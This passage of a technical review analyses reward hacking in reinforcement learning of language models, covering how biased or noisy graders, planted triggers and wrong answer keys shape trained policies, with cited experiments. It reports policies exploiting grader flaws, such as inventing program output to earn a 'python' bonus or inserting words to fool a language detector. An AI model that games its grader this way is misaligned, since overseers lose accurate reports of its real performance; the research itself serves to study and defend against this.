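A behavior that earns even a tiny bonus $\delta$ can spread quickly, because dividing advantages by the standard deviation magnifies small errors. If all responses to a prompt are equally good and noise is negligible, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\delta\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the share of responses that earn the bonus, and $\delta$ cancels out of the growth rate of $s$. This situation becomes more likely late in training, when most responses meet every criterion that the grader judges correctly.

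### Where a KL penalty stops the spread

In the simple model, the policy at time $t$ is the starting policy with each response reweighted by $\exp\big(t\,(r^*+b)\big)$. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/t$ has the same formula, so weakening the penalty has the same effect in this model as training longer without one.

Take a closing line that occurs in 1% of the starting policy's responses, is unrelated to their quality, and earns a bonus of 0.2. The optimum multiplies the odds of the line by $\exp(0.2/\beta)$. At $\beta$ = 0.05 this factor is $e^4$, or about 55, and the odds rise from 1 in 99 to 55 in 99, a share of about 36%. At $\beta$ = 0.02 the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the share exceeds 99%. The table adds other coefficients and a line that starts a hundred times rarer:

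| β | Final share, starting from 1% | Final share, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 0.04 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 69% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The share passes 50% when $\beta$ falls to $\delta/\ln\big((1-s)/s\big)$, where $s$ is the starting share. This threshold is about 0.043 for the common line and 0.022 for the rare one. The threshold depends on $s$ only logarithmically, so rarity gives limited protection once the penalty is weak. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds more generally that the effect of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty falls.

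These figures omit the division by the standard deviation. If the rewards had a constant standard deviation of 0.25, the bonus would count four times as much, and the line would reach 36% at $\beta$ = 0.2.

The policy in this example still gives the best answers that the penalty allows. Because the closing line is independent of quality, rewarding it increases the weight of good and bad responses by the same factor, so the average true reward is the same as under an unbiased grader, even though the proxy reward overstates quality by up to 0.2. The error can lower the true reward only if it is related to quality.

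### When false credit replaces true credit

When a grader marks each criterion only as met or not met, a trigger's effect on the reward depends on whether the response meets the criterion. A response that truly meets it already has full credit, so a trigger can raise the reward only for responses that fail it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* divides accepted responses into correct ones and hacks, and notes that the expected reward depends only on their total. The acceptance rate and the share of hacks can therefore rise together.

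Suppose a grader with a single criterion accepts every correct response, and also every response that contains a trigger. The trigger occurs in 1% of the starting policy's responses, independently of correctness. With a very weak KL penalty, the optimum is the starting policy restricted to the responses that the grader accepts. The starting accuracy then determines the damage:

| Correct responses at the start | Correct responses at the optimum |
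|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

With a perfect grader, every row would be nearly 100%. The trigger does severe harm on hard prompts, where the policy produces it more often than a correct answer, though the same trigger is almost harmless on easy prompts.

Ordinary gradients make the split more extreme. *Wrong the Same Way* shows that when two responses both earn full reward, probability moves towards the more common one. This stops only when the policy earns full reward on the prompt. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, a falsely accepted response can become more common than the correct one even if it starts out less common.

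Once every response contains the trigger, all rewards are equal, so training can no longer improve the answers. This explains how a plateau can occur. For a collapse to occur, producing the trigger must also make correct answers rarer.

Other criteria in a rubric can limit the effect of a trigger. The grader described earlier credits the bicarbonate calculation even if the response stops at 780 mEq and omits the safer dose, an error worth 3 points out of 23. A response that stops there also fails the dosing recommendation and the explanation of partial correction, which are worth 9 points together. If the grader judges those two correctly, the response scores 0.39 below a complete one. The false credit therefore weakens the incentive to add the safer dose but doesn't remove it.

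### Why systematic false negatives are milder

When the grader wrongly rejects a format, such as the unit "mmol" in the earlier example, the policy loses reward for correct answers in that format, but this error never rewards a wrong answer. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the format and still learn the task.

Suppose the starting policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, and half of those correct answers are in a format that the grader always rejects. With $\beta$ = 0.25, the optimal policy is correct 87% of the time, compared with 93% under a perfect grader. If the grader instead rejected half of all correct answers at random, the optimal policy would be correct 65% of the time. Random rejection does more damage because it lowers the average reward of every correct answer, while the systematic error leaves some correct answers with full reward, and the policy can shift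 toward those.

This escape requires a correct answer that the grader accepts. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in some domain, training on that domain can at best plateau. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the only truly good state has an observed reward of zero and looks like all the others. If the grader also accepts some wrong answers, as it does when the answer key is wrong, the policy learns those answers.

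Even when an acceptable answer exists, the policy may never sample it and so cannot learn it. If the grader always marks a rubric criterion "not met", that criterion has an effective weight of zero. The policy can still learn the other criteria, but it will sacrifice the rejected one whenever doing so helps it meet the others.

A policy that learns to avoid the error can get worse in another way. Suppose a grader recognises the explanation of partial correction only when it runs to several paragraphs. Among correct responses, this false negative acts as a bonus for length. The policy stays medically accurate but becomes long-winded, and a rubric without a criterion on length would not measure this decline.

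### Errors tied to single responses

The covariance equation seems to imply that a policy will also exploit fixed errors that follow no pattern across responses, since $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ is positive for these errors too. A policy that could set the probability of each response separately would drift towards the overrated ones.

A policy usually can't learn to repeat a particular response that the grader overrates, because there are too many possible responses. If each token carries half a bit of uncertainty, a typical response of 500 tokens has a probability of $2^{-250}$, or about $10^{-75}$. Even if training made that response a million times more likely, the policy would almost certainly never write it again. Only properties that responses share, such as an opening phrase or a method, recur in later samples. The errors on responses that share a property largely cancel. If they are independent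 with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average over $n$ responses has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. An error that is fixed for each response therefore acts during training like noise drawn afresh for each sample. Short answers are an exception, because a policy can write the same number or multiple-choice letter thousands of times.

Repeated selection among candidates is another exception. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to a hard problem, 10 of them correct, and the grader accepts all 10 along with 2% of the wrong ones. About 30 responses pass, and a third of them are correct. If the errors are redrawn each time the grader runs, a second grading removes nearly all the wrong responses and leaves a set that is 96% correct. If the errors are fixed, the second grading changes nothing, and a policy trained on the selected responses learns mostly from wrong answers.

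On a continuous scale, selection favours overrated responses even when the errors are independent of quality. If true quality and error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of 2.5 but an average true quality of only 1.25. A perfect grader would pick a response with an average quality of 1.77. Larger pools still improve true quality, which averages 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses.

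Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once people use it for control, and they distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches a region where the measure no longer relates to the goal as before. A grader that is accurate on the starting policy's outputs may be inaccurate on later ones.
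- **Causal:** someone changes the measure by a route that does not affect the goal. Thorough answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it thorough.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The paper includes incentives that backfire, as when a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

Training on a biased grader most closely resembles the cobra example, because the reward gives the policy an incentive to change a feature that barely varied when people first checked the grader. In the earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant calls the regressional effect by far the most benign, since the option with the highest score is still the best choice on average. Garrabrant recommends using a second measure with independent errors to estimate that option's true value, which is the purpose of a gold reward.

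### Heavy-tailed errors

That reassurance fails if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{ax}\,P(X>x)$ goes to infinity for every $a>0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may then fail to protect true quality, even if the error is independent of it. Their theorem has these conditions:

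- Each chosen token is simply added to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.
- Under the starting policy, the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean.

Under these conditions, for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon>0$, there is a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from the starting policy is below $\epsilon$. If true quality is not heavy-tailed under the starting policy, the average true quality of these policies approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. The theorem holds whether or not the error is independent of quality.

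The proof uses a policy that makes extreme rewards slightly more frequent. Suppose the chance of a reward above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, so rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises its average reward by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. Producing rewards above a million once in a million responses gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.00003. If rewards are normally distributed, the divergence instead grows with the threshold. It is about 5 for producing rewards above 10 standard deviations a tenth of the time, and about 50 for producing rewards above 100 standard deviations a hundredth of the time.

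The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are only one family of high-reward policies, and that the outcome depends on the course of training. The theorem also doesn't apply to bounded rewards, such as rubric rewards between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy at divergence $D$ can change the average of such a rubric reward by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, or 0.07 at a divergence of 0.01. Bounded rewards can still have ordinary bias, as the examples above show.

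A related theorem in the same paper covers selection by a threshold $t$ and does assume that error and true quality are independent. If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the tail of true quality is lighter by more than a factor of $t$, then the average quality of accepted responses returns to that of unselected ones as $t$ rises, because nearly every response above a very high threshold gets its score from a huge error.

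The average quality of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found mostly light tails, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. They conclude that reward models cause overoptimization mainly because their errors depend on quality.

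That dependence can be subtle. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The grader is exact on very good and very bad responses, but on those within one standard deviation of the average it makes errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses. However strict the selection, average quality never exceeds 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the normal tail pushes it to 1, the upper edge of the mediocre range.)

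El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. For normally distributed quality and error, the average quality of responses that score above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

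$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Cov}(b,r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*+b)}\;m.$$

The numerator is the same sum that determines how true quality grows in the covariance model, so selection and training lower true quality under the same condition. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case with heavy-tailed errors, largest on the worst responses, in which selection drives quality to its minimum. Quality falls faster in this case when the error's tail is lighter, so tail thickness alone does not predict the damage.

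## Experiments that flip rewards at random

To test the theory directly, researchers take a trusted checker, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, and flip its verdicts with a known probability during training. They then score the trained policy with the original checker. If the probability of a flip is $p$ for both right and wrong responses, J is $1-2p$, so flipping 10% of verdicts gives J = 0.8 and flipping half gives J = 0.

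Losses differ by a factor of about ten between published experiments with the same J. Much of that difference seems to depend on which verdicts flip together.

### Learning above and below J = 0

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs, using both positive and negative values of J. Over two passes through the training problems, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as their law of motion predicts.

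For J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi list the paper's results as 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% after clean training. The policy started at about 13%, so it made roughly two fifths of the clean gain with mostly false negatives and one fifth with mostly false positives. At the same J, false positives therefore reduced the gain more than false negatives did.

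In one mathematics experiment, training appeared to tolerate far more reward errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for all responses to some of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. With rewards reversed on half of the questions, the model learned nothing.

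Averaged over questions, J was 0.2 in the 40% run, yet the policy achieved 95% of the gain from clean rewards. Its low starting score, below 5%, may explain part of this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai, Wang and colleagues, reports 52% on the same benchmark for the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any training, so the low score probably means that the checker could not parse most of the answers. Presenting an answer properly is the same skill on every question, so the 60% of questions with correct rewards can outweigh the other 40%.

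The effect of reversed rewards also depends on the policy being trained. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. This model may be fragile even without noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained it on clean rewards, and its score on programming problems peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

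### Which verdicts flip together

The experiments by Plesner and colleagues are the closest to rubric grading. They trained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. Each test is like a rubric criterion, except that running the code determines whether it is met. The policy wrote a group of 16 programs for each problem, so each group had 48 verdicts.

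The experiments reversed verdicts with a probability of 10% in four patterns. For each pattern, the table gives the average share of tests passed on 90 held-out problems after training and a plausible counterpart in rubric grading. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

| What flips as a unit | Counterpart in a rubric | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | | 0.884 | 0.884 |
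| One verdict | A borderline judgment | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| All three verdicts on one program | A misread response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for all 16 programs | A misread criterion | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All 48 verdicts | None | 0.883 | 0.895 |

The clean and whole-group results are averages of three to six runs each, but the other rows come from only one or two, so their order is uncertain. Still, for both models, the two patterns that treat all 16 programs alike reduce performance less than the two that target individual programs or verdicts.

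Simple algebra explains why a whole-group flip does so little harm. It changes each reward from $r_i$ to $1-r_i$. The deviations from the group mean change sign, and the standard deviation stays the same. With $A$ for the clean advantages of the group, the corrupted ones are

$$A' = \begin{cases} A & \text{with probability } 1-p,\\ -A & \text{with probability } p,\end{cases} \qquad \mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-2p)\,A.$$

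Here the average update is exactly the clean update multiplied by J, even when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Each group trains the policy toward either the correct ranking or its exact reverse, and the correct ranking is the more frequent of the two as long as $p$ is below one half.

All four patterns have the same expected reward, but flipping single verdicts or single programs also creates rankings unrelated to quality. If all 16 programs in a group pass every test, flipping the whole group, or one test for the whole group, leaves the rewards equal, so the policy gets no update. Flipping single verdicts with 10% probability leaves all 48 verdicts unchanged in only 0.6% of such groups. In the rest, the update is entirely noise. Such all-passing groups become more common as the policy improves.

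Part of the extra loss may reflect slower learning. The Qwen runs with flips of single verdicts or single programs reached their best scores at steps 229 and 249 on average, near the end of training at step 259, so they may still have been improving. The corresponding GLM runs peaked at steps 119 and 59 and then declined. Slow learning alone does not explain that decline.

The authors studied whole-group flips in most detail, with Qwen3 8B and three to six runs per flip rate. The table shows how the average score over two late evaluations differed from the clean score of 0.890:

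| Groups flipped | J | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.7 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The losses stay within one point at noise levels up to 20%, but the intervals also allow losses of three or four points. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues therefore do not name a noise level that training tolerates. A preliminary check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, gave a similar result. Qwen3 8B improved from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped.

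The effect of noise also depends on how success is measured. With 40% of groups flipped, the chance that a single program passed all three tests fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%. These results, from two runs per setting, suggest that noise made the policy less reliable without narrowing the range of problems it could solve.

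A response without a block of code received a penalty of −0.25, which was never randomized in any run. Test scores stayed between 0 and 1 even when flipped, so a response with code scored higher than one without it in every group. Early responses often ran out of space before they produced any code. Some of the improvement under noise is therefore improvement in formatting, but the published records do not show how much.

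Plesner and colleagues also tried to compare false positives with false negatives, using 25 combinations of the two rates. For each group, their method randomly decided whether to turn all passes into failures and, separately, whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these happens, all rewards in the group are equal and the tests provide no signal. If both happen, the ranking reverses. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so the comparison cannot show which error is worse.

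The sweep provides an estimate of chance variation. Pairs of runs with exchanged rates should perform almost identically, but their best scores differed by up to 2.6 points, which is more than any loss in the table at rates up to 30%.

The sweep with reassuring results tested the error pattern least relevant to rubric training. A language model that grades sixteen medical answers will not reverse every verdict on all of them at once, but it may easily misjudge a borderline criterion or misread one answer. Flips that follow these patterns lowered performance by two to five points at a flip rate of only 10%.

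### Larger losses from independent flips

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the reward of each response separately. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, using Dr. GRPO. The next table compares their losses, in points of accuracy, with those from whole-group flips:

| J | Whole groups, Qwen3 8B, code | Single responses, Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Single responses, Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics |
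|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| 0.3 | | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | | 26.0 | 30.7 |

Gupta and Joshi report that losses in this study ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. The apparent conflict with the whole-group sweep largely disappears when the pattern of flips is the same. At J = 0.8, Qwen3 8B lost 2.1 points and GLM4 9B lost 4.9 when Plesner and colleagues flipped single programs, about as much as the two small models lost from flips of single responses.

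The training setup probably accounts for some of the remaining loss. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs had a fixed number of passes, a KL penalty and no clipping. The fixed number of passes and the KL penalty can each lower the final score under noise, and the published results do not separate their effects. Restoring clipping in a short run raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so the lack of clipping may also have made the noise more harmful.

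*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap, as it should if noise only slows learning. It trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with increasing numbers of responses per prompt. The gap in accuracy persisted, and additional responses brought sharply diminishing returns.

This result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The theory predicts that the gap closes with more training steps and no KL penalty. A larger group makes each update less erratic but does not change J. Anyone training for a fixed number of updates should still expect a loss that larger groups will not remove.

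The same study found that false negatives did more harm than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues observed. Differences in starting accuracy may explain the disagreement, because under the law of motion false positives do more harm only until half the responses are right. The code policy began far below that point. Grade-school problems are easier, so the mathematics policies may have spent most of their training above it. A run that records both error types at several accuracy levels would test this explanation.

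### Wrong answers in the key

Zhu and Kang argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that noise does far more damage than earlier work suggested. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer key contained the model's own wrong answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had used such a key in *Spurious Rewards* and reported accuracy on MATH-500 within 5% of clean training, although every answer in the key was supposedly wrong.

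Many of those answers were right. Zhu and Kang found 8 correct ones in a sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and sometimes the checker failed to recognise that two forms of an answer were equivalent. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers, used a program and a second model to compare these with the supposedly wrong ones, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems.

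On the cleaned set, a policy trained with a completely wrong answer key scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one from clean training, 10.0 points lower on AIME competition problems, and 8.5 points lower on AMC competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

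These errors are not random in the theory's sense, because whether a wrong answer receives credit depends on which wrong answer it is. The wrong answer in the key is a mistake the model already tends to make, and the policy earned 149% more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop in which training reinforces the model's existing errors.

They also object that Lv and colleagues' random reward flips are unrealistic, since a rule-based checker gives the same verdict every time. The objection is fair for checkers that use answer keys. It is weaker for language model graders, whose verdicts on the same answer can vary somewhat, though they also repeat some errors.

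The conflict comes mostly from the difference in error type and partly from the choice of words. A key with 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average. Plesner and colleagues lost more by flipping 10% of individual verdicts, yet they call imperfect graders good enough. Wrong keys also do less harm at the extreme. Reversing all verdicts gives J = −1 and should drive accuracy towards zero, whereas a completely wrong key still rewards well-formatted answers.

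Random answers in the answer key did more damage than the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random ones, the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one. This may be because a policy almost never guesses an arbitrary number. Nearly all groups of sampled answers would then receive no reward, and the rare update would reinforce a lucky guess.

Errors already present in a dataset had effects of similar size. The authors checked 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version than on the corrected one.

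### Correcting for known error rates

If a grader's error rates are known, a formula can undo their average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both adapt one from research on classifiers trained with noisy labels. With $\tilde r$ for the reward that the grader gives, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, J is 0.6. A response that the grader accepts then gets a reward of 1.5, and one that it rejects gets about −0.17. Because the grader accepts correct responses 70% of the time, their average reward is exactly 1, while the average for incorrect responses is 0.

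The correction formula has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1/J$. El Mansouri and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen3-0.6B at J = 0.7, where accuracy was 75.7% without the correction and 75.4% with it. When they divided instead by an estimate of the spread that clean rewards would have, accuracy rose to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% reached with clean rewards.

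The factor remains in Dr. GRPO, and the correction helped in all ten combinations of model and noise level. At J = 0.5, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% after clean training. At J = 0.1, it raised Llama-3.2-1B from 35.0% to only 38.5%, compared with 65.7% after clean training.

These recoveries are partial because the experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, $1/J$, whether the grader's verdict was right or wrong. Multiplying the KL penalty by $J$ and dividing the learning rate by $J$ would produce the same update. The correction therefore restores the balance between reward and penalty, but it amplifies the random variation along with the signal.

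At the three lowest noise levels, the corrected Llama runs scored 2.8 to 5.4 points above clean training. A correction can at best restore the clean signal on average, so the excess needs another explanation. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularization, which keeps the policy from fitting the training data too closely. Chance or a poorly tuned clean run could also explain the excess.

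The method also helped with two existing reward models, whose errors are unlikely to be purely random. The gains on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. The estimates of the error rates came from a sample in which half of the correct answers had been made wrong. These artificial mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than the policy's own.

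Cai and colleagues propose a second correction that needs only the false-negative rate. It gives a credited response the weight FNR and a rejected one the weight FNR − 1. With a false-negative rate of 30%, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7. Right responses then have an average weight of zero and wrong responses an average of −J, so the update still points in the right direction on average. Since both weights equal $\tilde r - (1-\mathrm{FNR})$, the method subtracts a fixed number from the reward where GRPO subtracts the group mean.

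During training, a small language model rechecked a sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which gave an estimate of the false-negative rate. The method using this estimate beat training on the rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points for four models, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. It was insensitive to errors in the estimated rate. The first correction became worse when the error rates were overestimated, because dividing by too small a value of J magnifies the noise.

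In the next experiment, error rates were no longer constant across responses. The false-positive rate was 20% for every response, but the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with either correction raised it to about 31%.

The theory of random errors does not predict this decline, since J was positive for every format, and it does not explain why corrections built for uniform noise recovered so much. The second method also changes how training computes advantages, so some of its benefit may be unrelated to noise.

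The corrections fail when the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang gave the second method the true error rates and trained with half of the key wrong. Neither it nor four algorithms designed to stabilise training in other ways consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. On the database queries, the correction made one model significantly worse. J is negative only on the problems with a wrong key, and a correction that uses a single rate for all problems cannot reverse the update on those problems alone. Doing so would require identifying the wrong answers, which would be enough to repair the key.

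### Why random rewards raised some scores

A reward that does not depend on the response has J = 0, so the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues nevertheless reported that GRPO with random rewards improved the mathematics scores of some Qwen models. If that result holds, gains under heavy noise do not prove that the policy learned from the signal left in the rewards.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute the effect to the training algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards, using four algorithms. Performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which closely follow the gradient of the average reward. It changed considerably under GRPO and its predecessor PPO, which both clip their updates. GRPO improved performance in one run and lowered it in another that differed only in the random seed.

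The next experiment reduced the problem to a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards the option that the starting policy preferred, but a plain policy gradient did not.

Clipping is a possible mechanism. Plesner and colleagues derive that when advantages of $A$ and $-A$ are equally likely, the expected objective is zero while the probability ratio stays within the clipping band. Once repeated updates on the same batch move the ratio outside the band, the expected update pushes it back.

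Clipping resists changes unevenly, depending on how likely a token already is. With a band of 20% on either side, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 90% is 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping can only resist decreases in its probability. For a token with a probability of 10%, clipping can resist both increases and decreases. Over many random updates, this difference could favour tokens that were already likely, as in the experiment with two options.

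Making a policy's usual behavior more frequent helps only if that behavior is better than average. According to Zhu and Kang, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from wrong answer keys to reasoning patterns that the models learned before reinforcement learning. This would explain why the effect appears in only some models, but not why its direction changed between two runs of the same model.

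Training was similarly unstable when Plesner and colleagues flipped half of all groups. The tests then carried no information on average, and only the penalty for missing code remained reliable. The best scores averaged 0.599, above the untrained model's 0.487, so the policy may first have learned to produce code. By the end of training the average had fallen to 0.355, with a standard deviation of 0.34 over the last two evaluations of four runs.

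## Experiments that plant a consistent error in the grader

To study systematic errors directly, experimenters take a grader they trust and give it one known flaw, such as passing every response that contains a certain word. The trusted version keeps scoring the same responses without influencing training, so every step has both a proxy reward and a gold reward. Egashira and colleagues used this design with a program that checks sums, and Wang and colleagues with a language model that grades with rubrics.

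### Single flaws in an arithmetic grader

Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, one from the Qwen family and one from the OLMo family, on problems such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. Each run had 500 updates, with 64 problems per update and four responses per problem. Both models began with a gold reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 under a faultless grader. The table shows how often the trained policies solved 500 new problems in a single attempt:

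| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Credits half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Credits answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
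| Credits answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Credits any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Credits any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The marker is the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. A policy can add it or leave it out without changing its arithmetic, so it learns the accepted format first and then the task. Egashira and colleagues call this a delay. When the grader required the marker, the delay still left OLMo 8.9 points lower at the end of the run.

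A more extreme grader rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English. At first, it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the program to misclassify its responses. The rejection rate fell quickly for both models. Accuracy then rose, though later than it did with the formula marker.

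Systematic false positives did far more damage. But a policy whose accuracy has plateaued can still be able to solve many more problems when given several attempts. When the grader gave credit for "Certainly", Qwen solved only 64.3% of problems on one attempt, but it solved 90.0% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training. When the grader gave credit for "python", Qwen solved only 4.0% in 16 attempts, so that policy had almost entirely stopped producing right answers.

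### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

Each policy learned to write the kind of response in which its rewarded word normally occurs, rather than just inserting the word into its usual answers. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" wrote polite, worked solutions and did the arithmetic. The policy rewarded for "Python" wrote programs, but it could not run them, so it invented the output. For example, it reported −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

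Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. They sample responses from the untrained model, compute each response's advantage $A^*$ from the gold reward, and average it over the set $S_t$ of responses that contain the trigger:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i).$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. When all responses belong to one group, $C$ equals $(1-s)\,d/\sigma$, where $s$ is the trigger's frequency, $d$ is the quality difference from the covariance argument, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards.

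To test the measure, they searched 10,240 responses for three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They trained one policy for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Four of these runs show the main pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
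| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | below −0.1 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive value led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. "Add the first" spread even from 5% because it appears in correct solutions, which training was already reinforcing. Frequency mattered more for phrases with a negative value. "Let me verify" disappeared as the policy learned to solve the sums, and the run ended about as well as a clean one. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt endlessly without answering.

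Gupta and Joshi say in summary that the loss follows conditional advantage times frequency. That product does not fit these runs. It is almost three times as large for "to the result" as for "add the first", yet the rewards for the two phrases are close. It is also negative for the other two phrases, one of which did no harm.

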